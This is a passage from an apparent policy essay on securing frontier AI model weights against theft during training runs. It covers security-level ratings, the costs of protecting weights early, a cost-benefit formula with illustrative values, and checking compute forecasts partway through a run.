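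Excluding state hackers is consistent with a rating of SL3. Excluding sophisticated insiders could help explain a rating just below SL3, because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Greenblatt had criticised a similar exclusion 15 months earlier.

In May 2025, one speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and starting on SL3. If this and the later estimate are both right, the companies have advanced less than one full level in a year and a half, while their models became far more capable. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A thief who stole the weights behind such a discovery might be able to use them to repeat it.

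None of this shows how well the companies protect checkpoints during a run. A rating covers every route to the weights, so one badly guarded copy can lower it even if the main store is excellent. A company could also defend its customer service well but have a poorly secured research cluster behind it.

### What early protection costs

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen told the Financial Times better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. Companies would also have to spend more, including on security staff. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff for security at ASL-3.

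How much these protections slow staff down depends largely on how access is designed. Suppose a researcher needs the weights five times a day and waits ten minutes each time for a second person to approve. The waiting takes 50 minutes, or about a tenth of an eight-hour day. If an interface can handle nine in ten of these requests without releasing the weights, the average wait falls to five minutes a day. A company that builds the interfaces first will therefore lose much less time than one that adds approvals to its existing workflow. Some research is hindered more than this, including safety research that depends on reading a model's internal signals. Outside testers also get less access, and METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security.

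Google DeepMind takes these drawbacks into account when it recommends a level for each threshold. For cyberattacks it recommends only level 2+, because automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage after a theft, and higher levels would slow innovation too much. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4 despite the effect on innovation, provided the whole field does the same.

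Its reasoning on biological and chemical weapons is less convincing. Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ there partly because the people who would gain most from such a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, which could give those people access.

Competition makes a company reluctant to pay for more protection than its rivals have. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows it to treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This is not a demanding standard, because two of the leading companies are at or just below SL3. Google DeepMind argues that strong security has limited value to society unless every developer adopts it, since a thief can steal from the weakest one. This is true when several companies have equally dangerous models, but not for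 the first company to reach a threshold.

Waiting can also disrupt training more than a company might expect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links OpenAI's two-week pause in August to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold. A company that had strengthened its research environments beforehand might have kept more of its chips on the planned training.

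These costs can be set against the risk of theft. Let p be the probability that the finished model will be over the threshold, q the chance that someone steals it during the timing gap under ordinary protection, and r the share of that chance that stronger protection removes. Let H be the expected harm if someone steals a dangerous model, C the cost of protecting the run from the start, and L the cost of adding the same protection in a hurry after a bad result. The developer pays L only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so early protection is worthwhile if

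p × q × r × H > C − p × L

As an illustration with made-up values, C is $100 million, L is $150 million, q is 1 per cent and r is a half. If the forecast puts p at 40 per cent, the right-hand side is $40 million, and early protection is worthwhile if H exceeds $20 billion. If p is 10 per cent, H has to exceed $170 billion. If one theft in a hundred would lead to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, H is $100 billion, and early protection is worthwhile when p is 40 per cent but not when it is 10 per cent.

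A developer does not need to be sure that a model will be dangerous before protecting its training run. If the chance is 40 per cent, the developer should protect the run even though the model will probably be harmless. The objection that forecasts are unreliable still has some force, because a developer with no idea whether the chance is 10 or 40 per cent does not know whether it is wasting money on protection.

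The company pays C, while most of H falls on other people, so a company that considered only its own losses would protect its weights too late even with a perfect forecast. This is the best argument for a legal requirement. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, supports one, and told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should have to. Rosen wants the government to help as well, by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

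The main argument for early protection, despite these drawbacks, is that protecting weights later cannot recover stolen ones. If tests show that a model is harmless, its developer can relax the protection, having lost some money and a few months of convenience. But if someone steals a dangerous model because it was poorly protected, the developer may never find out. This argument is weaker for very early checkpoints and for models that only match what anyone can already download. A developer could reasonably save the strictest measures for the later part of a training run, provided it had built them before the run began.

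### Checking the forecast during the run

Regularly measuring effective compute is an easy way for a developer to find out whether a forecast is wrong while it can still respond. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day pretraining run on a fixed number of chips and expects to finish at 6x the effective compute of its last tested model. Its threshold is 9x. At a steady rate the model would reach 9x on day 150, so the developer forecasts that the run will end below the threshold and uses ordinary protection.

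On day 25, staff measure the model at 2.4x instead of the expected 1.5x, because a new method works better than the small experiments had suggested. If the run continues at that rate, it will cross the threshold on about day 94 and end at 9.6x. The developer has 69 days' notice. Under the present policies, it might not learn of the problem until the full evaluation ended on day 160.

Its options for the 69 days depend on its preparations. If the stronger measures are ready, it can move the run under them within days. If they need six months, it has to pause the run, or end it early and accept a weaker model. A further measurement on day 50 would show whether the first result was a fluke and would still leave 44 days.

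An unexpectedly high figure from this check is a good reason to strengthen protection at once. A figure that matches the forecast is a much weaker reason to relax it, since reinforcement learning could still take a model that is on plan on day 100 past the threshold by day 130. Staff would need results from the finished model, with thorough elicitation, before lowering its protection.

Lowering protection also has to be a deliberate step, since it is harder to reverse than it looks. A company can restore a strict rule in a day, but by then copies of the weights may be on dozens of ordinary machines, and the company would have to find every one. It would be safer to relax the rules that slow researchers down, such as the second approval, and keep the limits on where copies may go. Then, if a new post-training method pushed the model over the threshold, the company would know where all its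 copies were.
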